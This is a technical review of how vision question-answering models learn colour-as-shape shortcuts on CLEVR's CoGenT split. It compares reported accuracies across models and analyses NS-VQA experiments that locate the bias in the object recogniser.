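# Colour–shape shortcuts in vision models and how a recogniser passes them to later reasoning

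## Background: shortcuts, and a dataset in which colour predicts shape

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model relies on a correlation in its training data and fails when that correlation changes. For example, if the cubes in the training images are nearly always blue and the cylinders nearly always red, a neural network can learn to identify shape from colour, and it will then call a red cube a cylinder. Many systems that answer questions about images use a network to list the objects it detects and a second component to compute an answer from that list. A wrong shape in the list can therefore lead to a wrong answer even when the computation is correct.

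The idea predates the term "shortcut learning". Psychologists had long known of Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people who asked the questions. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered many such cases from machine learning and argued that they share one cause. In one case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's overall pneumonia rate.

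### Terms

Another of their examples is a network that recognises cows well in ordinary photographs but fails when the cow stands on a beach. Suppose a farmer uses this network to count a herd. The network labels every animal in a photograph, and a short program counts the "cow" labels.

An *attribute* is a labelled property of an object, such as an animal's species, colour or size. A *cue* is any property of the image from which a model can predict the label. The animal's outline and the grass behind it are both cues for "cow", although the grass is not an attribute of the animal. Most photographs of cows show pasture, and this link between grass and cows is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link in the training data that does not hold where the model is later used. The rule "grass, therefore cow" is the *shortcut*. The network is the *recogniser*, the learned component that turns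 an image into object labels or features. The counting program is the *reasoner*, which computes an answer from the recogniser's output. On the beach the recogniser detects no cows, so the reasoner returns zero even though it counts correctly.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task and on where the model is used. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with coloured shapes in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. If colour and shape go together in training, a model that relies on colour will do well at naming colours and badly at naming shapes. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a correlation may still hold when the model is used in another city but fail on another continent.

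The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins of such correlations. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Researchers also create the second kind on purpose to see how a model handles them.

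### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the rest. The test images are new to the model, but they come from the same source and so have the same correlations.

Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also solve a held-out test with the same layout. The simple network they trained learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they put the stars and moons in other places.

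Any two rules that give the same answer on every image a data source can produce will get the same score on any test from that source, however large. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in working systems, from medical imaging to language processing, where one training procedure can return many models with equally strong held-out scores that behave very differently in use.

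A held-out score can even favour the model that does worse once the data change. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, found this outside vision. Their models used measurements of a mathematical function to predict which of two optimisation programs would do better on it. The researchers then stretched the function's values, which changed many of the measurements but not the behaviour of either program. A model that used all the measurements explained 85% of the variation on the original test (an R² of 0.85) but 23% after the stretching. A model restricted to measurements that the stretching cannot alter explained 45% both times.

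To expose a shortcut, then, a tester needs images in which the suspected cue and the correct label come apart.

### CLEVR and its two colour conditions

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes with questions about them, to diagnose the weaknesses of question-answering systems. Each scene holds three to ten objects. An object is a cube, cylinder or sphere, in one of eight colours, in shiny "metal" or matte "rubber", and large or small, which makes 3 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 96 kinds. The generator picks attributes and positions at random, so colour does not predict shape in the standard version.

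Every image comes with a complete record of its objects, and every question with a small program that computes the answer from that record. For "How many red things are there?", the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. This suits systems that divide the work between a recogniser and a reasoner. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes one such system, in which an object detector outputs one line of facts per object and a logic program derives the answer from those lines. A sample of these facts lists two small green rubber cubes and a small blue metal cylinder.

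Johnson and colleagues also made a version in which colour does predict shape, the Compositional Generalization Test, or CoGenT. It comes in two conditions, and the dataset's official page, *CLEVR* (2017), gives the palettes:

| Shape | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| Cylinder | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow |
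| Sphere | all eight | all eight |

The training set has 70,000 images, all in condition A. The validation and test sets each have 15,000 images in condition A and 15,000 in condition B, so a researcher can train in A and measure accuracy in both. Condition A contains 16 of the 24 possible colour–shape pairs. Condition B also contains 16, made up of the same eight sphere pairs and the eight cube and cylinder pairs that A leaves out.

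The three objects in the sample of facts above all have colour–shape pairs from condition B. A recogniser that had learned to infer shape from the colours of condition A would list them as cylinder, cube, cylinder. The logic program would then count one cube instead of two, but it would still correctly count three small things.

### What colour is worth as a cue

Suppose the three shapes are equally common and each shape takes the colours in its palette equally often. Then 24 typical objects from condition A include eight cubes (two in each of four colours), eight cylinders (two in each of the other four) and eight spheres (one in each colour). Two cubes and one sphere are brown, so a brown object is a cube with probability 2/3. The same is true of the other cube colours, and a red, green, purple or cyan object is a cylinder with probability 2/3.

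A model that uses only colour should therefore predict "cube" for four colours and "cylinder" for the rest. It gets all 16 cubes and cylinders right and all eight spheres wrong, for an accuracy of 67%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

To do better, the model has to identify the spheres. Colour doesn't help, because spheres make up a third of the objects of every colour. But the model needs very little geometry, since a sphere is round all over, while cubes and cylinders both have flat faces. The rule "round means sphere, otherwise go by colour" gets all 24 objects right in condition A without using form to distinguish cubes from cylinders. In condition B it still gets every sphere right but gets every cube and cylinder wrong.

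| Rule for naming the shape | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess blindly | 33% | 33% |
| Colour only | 67% | 0% |
| Round means sphere, otherwise colour | 100% | 33% |
| Actual geometry | 100% | 100% |

CoGenT therefore offers only a partial shortcut. A network that scores perfectly in condition A must have learned to recognise roundness, but it may have learned nothing else about shape. If so, it scores 33% in condition B, the same as random guessing, but all its errors swap cubes and cylinders. These figures are for naming single objects, and accuracy on whole questions will differ because many questions never mention shape.

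The 67% depends on the shapes being equally common. If the 16 colour–shape pairs were equally common instead, half of all objects would be spheres, a brown object would be a cube only half the time, and guessing from colour alone would be no more accurate than always answering "sphere". The rule that adds roundness would still score 100% in A.

In Condition A, shape predicts colour much less well than colour predicts shape, so colour is a far more useful shortcut for a network to learn. A model that named colours from shape alone would be right for a quarter of cubes, a quarter of cylinders and an eighth of spheres, or 21% of objects overall, compared with 12.5% by chance.

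Whether colour counts as a spurious cue in CoGenT depends on the definition. Tanaka and colleagues call a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the answer that the relevant feature lacks, but carries none in later use. Colour in CoGenT hardly meets this standard, because an object's geometry already determines its shape and colour adds nothing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a feature spurious if it is irrelevant to the intended task, even if the correlation is perfect. This definition fits CoGenT better. The stricter one does apply when the geometry is hard to see, as with a small or half-hidden object, because colour would then improve the guess.

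### Relying on the wrong cue, and failing to recombine

Models trained in condition A make more errors in condition B. The one in *Transparency by Design* (2018) answered 98.8% of questions correctly in condition A but only 75.4% in condition B. Such a drop does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut, because it can get a brown cylinder wrong for another reason.

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known attributes. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with fruit. A model trained on yellow apples and green bananas should recognise a green apple, because its training data included both the colour and the fruit. A model may lack this ability without preferring colour to shape. It might have stored "yellow apple" as a single pattern, so that a green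 apple matches none of its stored patterns.

A robotics experiment shows that a model can fail without following the shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models on two tasks, each always filmed from its own camera angle, then tested them with each language instruction paired with the other task's angle. They counted successes and, separately, trials in which the robot went for the bowl that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction. π0 succeeded in 0% of these crossed trials and followed the camera angle in 99%, while SmolVLA succeeded in 10% and followed the camera angle in none. Success rates alone would not have shown that only π0 was using the shortcut.

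CoGenT tests both recombination and reliance on shortcuts, because condition B contains eight colour–shape pairs that are absent from condition A, and the colour rule from condition A gives the wrong shape for each of them. Johnson and colleagues presented it as a test of recombination, asking whether models represent colour and shape separately or memorise the combinations, and the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes it in similar terms. It serves equally well as a test of shortcuts. In *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021), the training images contain "shortcut opportunities", such as a digit 2 that is always blue, and "generalization opportunities", such as a 3 and a 4 that each appear in both red and green. Condition A has both, since colour perfectly distinguishes cubes from cylinders, but spheres appear in all eight colours,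 which is evidence that colour and shape can vary independently.

The spheres give a model a way to infer the colour–shape pairs missing from condition A. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that two combinations per attribute value are enough for perfect recombination if the model represents an object as a sum of separate parts, one per attribute. Condition A has at least two, because every colour occurs on spheres and on one other shape. For example, adding the representations of a red cylinder and a brown sphere, then subtracting that of a red sphere, cancels the red and sphere parts and leaves a brown cylinder. Without spheres, each colour would occur on only one shape and this subtraction would be impossible. The images of condition A therefore contain enough information for a model that keeps attributes separate, so a failure in condition B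 reflects what the model learned from them. More images of the same 16 pairs would probably not help, since the same paper found that a greater variety of combinations improved recombination but a greater number of images did not.

A different choice of missing pairs could test recombination alone only approximately, because leaving out any pair creates some correlation. If brown cylinders are missing from the training data, for example, brown is evidence against "cylinder". *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors* (2022) makes the related observation that models trained on fewer combinations have more opportunities to use shortcuts. It is easier to test for shortcuts without novelty, since a dataset can include every pair but make some of them rare, and errors on the rare pairs then can't be attributed to novelty. With CoGenT itself, the best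 evidence is the kind of error. A model that relies on colour will call a brown cylinder a cube nearly every time, whereas there is no particular reason for unfamiliarity alone to produce "cube" more often than "sphere".

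## Tests on colour–shape pairs absent from training

Johnson and colleagues ran the first test on CoGenT when they introduced it. They trained several question-answering models in condition A and then asked them, in both conditions, about the colour and material of particular objects. The most accurate model used attention, so it learned to give more weight to the parts of the image relevant to the question. When asked the colour of a cube or cylinder, this model was right 85% of the time in condition A and 51% in condition B. On questions about material, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy did not fall.

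Spheres are a control, because they come in all eight colours in both conditions. Every model named the colour of spheres about as well in B as in A, so the fall for cubes and cylinders comes from their new colours rather than from a general difference between the two image sets. The small fall for material makes sense because CoGenT does not tie material to shape or colour. Johnson and colleagues reasoned that a model which has seen metal cubes and red metal objects can recognise the material of a red metal cube.

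They concluded that models learn strong biases about the colours of objects and cannot overcome them when conditions change. The attention model's 51% accuracy in condition B suggests a somewhat weaker bias. A model that always chose from the palette it had learned for each shape would get the colour of every cube and cylinder in condition B wrong, but the attention model kept about 60% of its accuracy from condition A, so it must often have named the colour it saw.

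### Overall accuracy since 2017

Later papers usually give one figure per condition, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The models differ mainly in how they get from question to answer:

- IEP translates the question into a program and assembles a network from small modules, one for each step.
- FiLM has no modules. It uses the question to rescale and shift the features that an image network computes.
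- TbD, the model from *Transparency by Design*, assembles modules as IEP does, but most of them pass on only a map of the image regions they have selected.
- MAC works through a series of attention steps.
- MDETR is a transformer that its developers pretrained on images paired with text.
- LEFT has a language model write the program.

In *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios*, Jaiswal, Roy and colleagues (2024) presented IPRM, a model that carries out six operations in parallel at each of nine steps. *NeSyCoCo*, by Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2025), builds on LEFT. It gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for "red" and another for "cube", then multiplies the two to find red cubes. LEFT instead takes the lower of two unscaled scores, so a concept with generally low scores can determine the result.

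The table gives accuracies for models trained only on condition A. The figures for IEP and TbD come from *Transparency by Design*, those for MAC, MDETR and IPRM from Jaiswal and colleagues, and those for LEFT and NeSyCoCo from Kamali and colleagues.

| Model | Supervision beyond questions and answers | A | B | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEP | Programs | 96.6% | 73.7% | 22.9 |
| FiLM | None | 98.3% | 75.6% | 22.7 |
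| FiLM with recombined questions | None | 98.3% | 78.8% | 19.5 |
| TbD | Programs | 98.8% | 75.4% | 23.4 |
| MAC | None | 99.0% | 78.3% | 20.7 |
| MDETR | Bounding boxes | 99.8% | 76.7% | 23.1 |
| LEFT | Programs written by a language model | 99.5% | 76.2% | 23.3 |
| IPRM | None | 99.1% | 80.3% | 18.8 |
| NeSyCoCo | Programs written by a language model | 99.6% | 78.8% | 20.8 |

FiLM has two rows because its developers tested it with and without an adjustment to its internal settings at test time. It scored 78.8% with the adjustment, the only figure Jaiswal and colleagues list, and 75.6% without it. To answer "How many cyan cubes are there?", for example, the developers took FiLM's settings for the same question about cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres.

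Accuracy in condition B has risen by less than seven points since IEP, and higher accuracy in A has not reliably meant higher accuracy in B. MDETR has the highest score in A but scores lower than MAC, IPRM and NeSyCoCo in B. Extra supervision from programs or bounding boxes has not reliably helped either, as IPRM has the best result in B and had none. A program can specify the step of selecting the cubes, and a bounding box marks where an object is, but the model must still learn what a cube looks like from images in which no cube is red.

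The wider results give little support to Kamali and colleagues' interpretation of their result, which is that systems with symbolic programs generalise better than networks trained end to end. LEFT, which uses programs, ties with MDETR in their comparison. IPRM, which doesn't use programs, scores higher than NeSyCoCo, and the program-based NS-VQA loses more accuracy than any other model in the table. Differences of half a point mean little, since Jaiswal and colleagues report 76.7% accuracy for MDETR in B and Kamali and colleagues report 76.2%.

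In the newest attempt, *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026) represent a scene by features that are each meant to stand for one concept, such as "red" or "cube". During training they alter all of these features except one, encode the result again, and penalise the model if the remaining feature has changed. They also swap one concept for another inside the model, for instance to turn a red cube into a yellow one, and require the answer to change accordingly. This trains the model on combinations that no training image contains. Du and colleagues use only the correct answers as labels and report beating the previous best method on CoGenT by 1.5%. Even on top of IPRM's 80.3%, a gain of that size would leave a gap of about 17 points between the conditions.

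### Shape and colour measured separately

Overall accuracy can hide how badly a model recognises shapes, because the model can answer many questions correctly without identifying every shape they mention. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with two brown cubes. A model that cannot find the cylinder will still answer "brown", whichever cube it picks.

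*Transparency by Design* therefore looked at shape and colour separately. Its researchers generated 1,000 images and checked how often TbD identified each attribute, depending on whether the object's colour–shape pair belonged to condition A or condition B:

| Probability of identifying | Pair from A | Pair from B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Colour | 0.91 | 0.84 |

TbD answered 75.4% of the questions in condition B correctly, but it identified the shape of only 22% of objects with colour–shape pairs from B. Random guessing among three shapes would get 33%. This counts against the idea that unfamiliar objects merely confused TbD, though the comparison with chance is rough because a TbD module can also miss an object.

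TbD's attention maps illustrate these errors. Its "cube" module takes in image features and produces a map with a value between 0 and 1 at each position, where high values indicate a cube. In one example image, the module correctly selected a gray cube and a blue cube, but it missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. Both errors fit a colour rule, since in condition A cylinders can be cyan but not brown, and cubes can be brown but not cyan. The missed cube could also be a simple failure to recognise something new, but the attention on the brown cylinder is harder to explain that way. The "brown" module correctly selected both the brown sphere and the brown cylinder, although the training data contained no brown cylinders.

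A single image is weak evidence, but the probabilities support the same conclusion. The maps are also a fairly reliable record of what the model selected. On ordinary CLEVR images, the maps from this version of TbD marked the correct regions with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.90.

An error in one map affects every later step. To answer "How many cubes are there?", TbD passes the "cube" map to a module that counts the selected objects. If the map leaves out the cyan cube, the counting module cannot restore it.

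### Why one model erred on colour and the other on shape

The early attention model lost 34 points on colour, whereas TbD lost only seven. The two results do not directly conflict, because they come from different measurements and Johnson and colleagues gave separate results for colour and material but not for shape. Their model may have had trouble with shape as well. The difference in colour still needs an explanation.

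Johnson and colleagues' model probably learned the bias in the layers that combine the image with the question, rather than in the image features. Both models start from a 14 × 14 grid of features computed by ResNet-101, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Johnson and colleagues did not train this network any further, so it cannot have learned the palettes of condition A.

One possible explanation, which neither paper tests, is that the model infers likely colours from the wording of the question. In condition A, the word "cube" narrows the possible colours from eight to four before the model has used the image. If the model cannot tell whether an object is blue or cyan and the question calls it a cube, "blue" is always the better answer in condition A and always the worse one in condition B. The word "sphere" rules out no colours, which would explain why colour accuracy for spheres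 did not fall.

TbD largely lacks this route from word to colour. The word "cube" selects a module that finds cubes and outputs only a map of their locations. The module that then names the colour receives this map and the image features, but not the word. The same reasoning suggests that TbD's shape errors are visual, because its "cube" module receives no colour word when the question is only about cubes.

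FiLM's results offer some indirect support for this explanation. Replacing its settings for a question with a combination of its settings for other questions changes how the model encodes that question, without changing the image or the trained weights. This method raised accuracy from 71.5% to 80.7% on the questions it applied to, about a third of those in condition B. At least part of FiLM's error therefore depended on how it encoded the question. A more direct test would compare questions that name the shape with questions that only say "thing", since CLEVR contains both.

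Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, point out that CoGenT restricts the images but not the questions, so a training question may mention a colour–shape pair that no training image contains. In condition A, for example, the correct answer to "How many red cubes are there?" is always zero. A model could learn this from the text alone and keep answering zero in condition B, even if it recognised every red cube.

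### More pairs or more images

All the models in the table learned from the same 16 colour–shape pairs. To test the effect of changing the training data, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues built CLEVR-HOPE, which has 29 training sets, each missing one pair of attribute values, such as "rubber cylinder" or "cyan cylinder". Unlike CoGenT, CLEVR-HOPE removes the pair from the questions as well as the images. They compared accuracy on questions about the missing pair with accuracy on questions about familiar pairs.

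For the main model, a transformer called LXMERT, the difference averaged five to six points, and it stopped shrinking as the training set grew from 25,000 to 560,000 questions. The difference depended on how many combinations the two attributes allow. Size and material have only four combinations, while colour and shape have 24. When the missing pair came from attributes with six combinations, the difference settled at 7 to 14 points. With 16 or more combinations, it was usually close to zero.

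Colour and shape are easier to recombine in CLEVR-HOPE than the CoGenT results would suggest. Leaving out cyan cylinders lowered LXMERT's score only slightly, whereas models trained in CoGenT's condition A lose around 20 points. This is probably because colour predicts shape much better in CoGenT. If all pairs except cyan cylinders are equally common in CLEVR-HOPE, guessing shape from colour alone is right for at most 8 objects in 23 (35%), no better than always answering "cube". In condition A, colour alone gives 67% if the three shapes are equally common. CLEVR-HOPE therefore tests recombination with almost no shortcut available, which suggests that CoGenT's large fall is due more to the correlation between colour and shape than to the novelty of the pairs.

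The comparison has a weakness, however, because LXMERT relies on a pretrained object detector that the researchers did not alter. The detector may already have been able to distinguish shapes, in which case it could not have learned a colour shortcut from the restricted images. CoGenT also leaves out eight pairs instead of one, and its training questions can mention the omitted pairs.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues could not separate the effects of the number of combinations and the kind of attribute in their main experiment, so they also ran a version with only colour–shape pairs. They trained LXMERT on 4, 8, 16 or 24 pairs and found a larger difference with fewer pairs. Variety therefore matters even when the attributes stay the same. But fewer pairs also make colour a better shortcut, so the larger difference may not come only from less practice at recombining.

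*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* studied networks that name attributes without answering questions. Its experiments use two attributes with *n* values each. The training images show each value in *k* combinations, and the test covers the remaining combinations. With four colours, four shapes and *k* = 2, for example, a network trains on 8 of the 16 pairs. The researchers favoured the networks, for example by choosing the point in training with the highest accuracy on the test pairs.

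The networks relied on spurious features when trained on few combinations. With more combinations, their features distinguished the attribute values but did not combine by simple addition. The networks represented an object as a sum of separate parts, one for each attribute, only when the variety of combinations was high.

This helps explain why models fail in condition B even though the spheres in condition A provide enough information to work out the missing pairs. Two shapes per colour are enough for a network that already represents objects as such a sum, but may be too few for a network to learn that representation.

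### How far apart training and test objects are

Camposampiero and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zurich argued that results on recombination are hard to compare because some tests use objects much closer to the training data than others do. They proposed a similarity index, *c*, the number of attribute values that every test object is certain to share with at least one training object. If *c* is 0, some test objects have values absent from the training data. If *c* equals the number of attributes, every combination in the test also appears in the training data.

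Suppose the attributes are size, colour and shape, and the test includes small blue cubes. With *c* = 2, only the full combination is missing from training. A network that has stored "small cube" as a single pattern can still succeed, because the training data include small cubes in other colours. With *c* = 1, the training data contain no small cubes, no blue cubes and no small blue objects, so this network fails.

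CoGenT's place on the scale depends on which attributes one counts. If all four count, a small brown rubber cylinder from condition B shares three values with a small brown rubber cube from condition A, so *c* is 3 and CoGenT looks easy. If only colour and shape count, the cylinder shares one value of two and *c* is 1. The second count fits the difficulty better, because a network that stores colour and shape as a single pattern will fail. It also matches what Camposampiero and colleagues call pair-wise evaluation, in which they leave out combinations of only two attributes at a time. CoGenT is probably still harder than their version. They removed about 10% of the data, whereas condition A lacks a third of all colour–shape pairs, and in the remaining pairs colour always distinguishes cubes from cylinders.

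The researchers trained more than 5,000 models on six image datasets, including CLEVR. No model succeeded when *c* was 0, and nearly all were perfect when every combination had appeared in training. In between, accuracy mostly rose with *c*. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% when *c* was at least 2 but did poorly when it was 1. Pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch, and training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference.

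The design of the network mattered more. Some models used a separate network for each attribute, so that learning to name colours could not affect the features used for naming shapes. These outscored the best ordinary design by 21% on average, but they needed three to six times as many additional parameters as the basic network had in total. The researchers then designed Attribute Invariant Networks, which separate only the first layer and the final output for each attribute and share everything in between. This adds 6% to 16% to the size of the network. On unseen combinations in CLEVR, where a prediction counted only if every attribute was right, the results were:

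| Design | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| One shared network (ResNet-18) | 24.7% |
| Attribute Invariant Network | 54.3% |
| Separate network for each attribute | 54.0% |

Both designs more than double the accuracy of the shared network, but they still fail on nearly half the images. A likely reason is that the shape encoder, though separate, still receives the full-colour image and can learn to use colour if it predicts the shape labels. Camposampiero and colleagues prove that only errors in naming shape alter the shape encoder during training. They do not prove that the encoder ignores colour, and they say that neither design guarantees full independence between attributes.

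### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

These models only name attributes, so their errors arise in recognition. The accuracies on CoGenT are harder to interpret because answering a question takes several steps. Suppose a scene contains two cubes and a brown cylinder, and a model answers that there are three cubes. Its image features may represent the cylinder as a cube, or the features may be correct and a later layer may have learned to count brown objects as cubes. Both faults produce the same answer, so a fall in accuracy from 99% to 76% is not enough to identify which component failed. A network trained end to end may not even have a clear boundary between recogniser and reasoner.

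CLEVR-HOPE includes simpler tests that show a single object and ask only whether, for example, any rubber cylinders are visible. LXMERT's accuracy on these tests was still six to eight points lower for pairs missing from training than for familiar ones, about the same gap as on complicated questions. Long chains of reasoning are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the model might still have failed either to recognise the object or to connect it with the words.

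A more direct method is to replace one component and measure again. Johnson and colleagues noted that CLEVR's record of each scene could replace a system's vision, giving it "perfect sight". Jaiswal and colleagues did something similar with GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs. IPRM normally scored 60.3% on GQA but reached 87.2% on the validation set when they trained it with the correct location and attributes of every object. About two thirds of its errors disappeared, which suggests that most came from recognition.

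## Finding the bias in one component: the NS-VQA experiments

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduces NS-VQA, a question-answering system whose components can be replaced one at a time on CoGenT. The recogniser turns the image into a table of objects without access to the question, and the reasoner then answers the question from that table alone. A researcher can therefore retrain the recogniser without changing anything else.

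When trained in condition A, NS-VQA answered 99.8% of questions correctly in A and 63.9% in B. Yi and colleagues then changed the recogniser in four ways to find out what caused the 36-point drop.

### The three parts and their training data

The *scene parser* is the recogniser. It uses Mask R-CNN, an object detector, to outline each object in the image, and it discards any detection with a confidence below 0.9. It then gives each remaining object a size, shape, material, colour and position. For one scene from ordinary CLEVR, the table looks like this, apart from the coordinates:

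| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Sphere | Rubber | Gray |
| 2 | Small | Cube | Metal | Gray |
| 3 | Large | Cylinder | Rubber | Gray |
| 4 | Large | Sphere | Metal | Red |
| 5 | Small | Sphere | Metal | Red |
| 6 | Small | Cube | Rubber | Yellow |

The *question parser* is a neural network that translates the question into a program, a list of steps such as "keep the cylinders" or "count". The *executor* runs this program on the table. It is a set of short Python functions, one for each kind of step, and is not trained.

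Suppose the question is about the material of the gray ball that is the same size as the cylinder. The executor finds the cylinder (object 3), selects the other objects of that size (objects 1 and 4), keeps the gray ones (object 1), keeps the spheres (still object 1) and returns "rubber". This cylinder is gray, and condition A has no gray cylinders. If the scene parser had labelled it a cube, the executor would have found no cylinder to start from.

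CLEVR's images come without object masks, the outlines that Mask R-CNN needs for training, so Yi and colleagues rendered their own images with CLEVR's software. For CoGenT, they rendered 4,000 images using condition A's palettes and trained the scene parser on the masks and correct attributes. At three to ten objects per scene, that is roughly 26,000 labelled objects.

The question parser first learned from 500 condition A questions paired with correct programs. It then learned by reinforcement from questions and answers alone. The parser generated a program, the executor ran it, and the parser received a reward if the answer was right.

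Most of the models in the earlier comparison learned from answers, whereas this recogniser was trained with the correct shape of every object. These labels did not prevent the bias, because the rule based on roundness and colour fits every label in condition A as well as real geometry does.

### Five versions of the recogniser

The table gives the accuracy of the whole system for each version of the recogniser. Yi and colleagues trained the question parser only in condition A, and the executor never changed.

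| Recogniser | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on 1,000 images from B | 64.9% | 98.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on 4,000 images from A and 1,000 from B | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Trained on A, with a separate greyscale network for shape | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Trained on ordinary CLEVR | 99.8% | 99.7% |

In the version trained on ordinary CLEVR, the recogniser had no colour shortcut to learn, because colour does not predict shape in that dataset. The system lost only a tenth of a point between A and B, which rules out the question parser and the executor as sources of the bias.

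The question parser could well have been at fault. Reinforcement rewards any program that produces the right answer, even if the program is wrong. On ordinary CLEVR, a question parser given 500 programs recovered the correct program for 88% of questions. Yi and colleagues show a case where a program with superfluous steps still gives the right answer. Wrong programs have more chances to earn the reward in condition A, because any program that returns zero is rewarded when the question asks how many red cubes there are. If the question parser had learned many such programs, the system would have failed in condition B even with a perfect table.

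Later work also suggests that translating questions into programs is easy. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt NS-VQA for scenes of vehicles and found that a simple network translated more than 99% of questions correctly.

Yi and colleagues then fine-tuned the recogniser on 1,000 labelled images from condition B, but used no new questions or programs. Accuracy in B rose to 98.9%, so the images in B are not harder in themselves. But accuracy in A fell to 64.9%.

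Fine-tuning on B reversed the colour shortcut without removing it. B swaps A's palettes exactly, so a recogniser that relies on colour should do about as badly on A after learning B's colours as it did on B after learning A's. The scores were close, at 64.9% on A and 63.9% on B.

Novelty cannot explain the errors in A. The original training images contained around 2,000 brown cubes, if the shapes were equally common, and the recogniser handled these well until it was trained on 1,000 images in which brown things were cylinders or spheres. Calling this forgetting does not fully explain it, because cubes have the same geometry in both conditions, and a recogniser that had learned what a cube looks like would have had little to forget.

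When fine-tuned on A and B together, the system scored at least 99% in both conditions, so the network is capable of recognising all 24 colour–shape pairs.

It also shows how few images from condition B are needed to make the shortcut less useful. When a fifth of the images come from B, a fifth of the cubes and cylinders break condition A's colour rule. Cubes and cylinders make up two thirds of all objects if the shapes are equally common, so a network that kept the rule would get about 13% of its training labels wrong, compared with none when all the images come from A.

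Yi and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise shape from greyscale images, none of them from B. Accuracy in B was 98.4%, even though greyscale keeps differences in brightness that may partly reveal the colour. They concluded that the original recogniser had learned to classify shape by colour.

The result also shows that the faulty labels in the original table were the shapes. The greyscale network supplied only the shapes, so the colours, materials and sizes must have come from a recogniser trained on colour images from condition A. The system could not have answered 98.4% of questions correctly if it had often missed objects in B or got their colours wrong.

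Small differences between these scores mean little. Each condition has about 150,000 test questions, so chance in the choice of questions has little effect, but retraining the model can change the result. Li and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.4 points across three runs of their NS-VQA. Variation of that size could explain the difference between 98.4% and 99.0%, but the falls of about 35 points are far too large for it to explain.

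### Why the fall was so large

Of the models compared so far, NS-VQA ties with MDETR for the highest accuracy in condition A but has the lowest in condition B. Even an older attention model with only 80.3% in A scored 68.7% in B, almost five points more than NS-VQA.

One possible reason is that the reasoner can use only what is in the table. In TbD, modules receive the image features again at each step, so a mistake about an object in one step need not recur in the next. NS-VQA assigns each object one shape before it starts on the question, so if that shape is wrong, every step that uses it relies on the same wrong entry. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The recogniser's small training set could also be a reason, since the other models could use all 70,000 images from condition A. But more images with the same palettes would have left the colour rule just as accurate.

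### The missing control

The greyscale version's shape network receives no colour information, and it is a separate network that only recognises shape. Either difference from the original could have helped.

Separating the shape network from the colour network might matter because, as in the models of Camposampiero and colleagues, it keeps features learned for naming colours from being used to name shapes. But a separate shape network could still learn to use colour, because colour predicts its labels.

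Training a separate shape network on the same images in colour would tell these explanations apart. If the system then scored about 64% in B, the greyscale result would be due entirely to removing colour. If it scored about 98%, the result would be due to separating the shape network, and the greyscale images would have been unnecessary. A score in between would mean that both had contributed. Yi and colleagues do not report this control.

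### Sixteen classes that may have had no examples

The original recogniser's output layer may also have been a handicap. For ordinary CLEVR, the supplement to *Neural-Symbolic VQA* describes a detector that sorts objects into 48 classes, one for each combination of shape, material and colour (3 × 2 × 8), so "blue rubber cube" and "blue rubber cylinder" are separate classes.

Johnson and colleagues' palettes leave eight colour–shape pairs out of condition A, and each pair comes in two materials. If the detector for CoGenT had the same design, 16 of its 48 classes had no training examples.

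A classifier of this kind almost never predicts a class that had no training examples. It computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With the usual training loss, the gradient for a class's score is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave the class and *y* is 1 if the class is correct and 0 if it isn't. For a class without examples, *y* is always 0, so the gradient is always positive and each training step pushes the score down.

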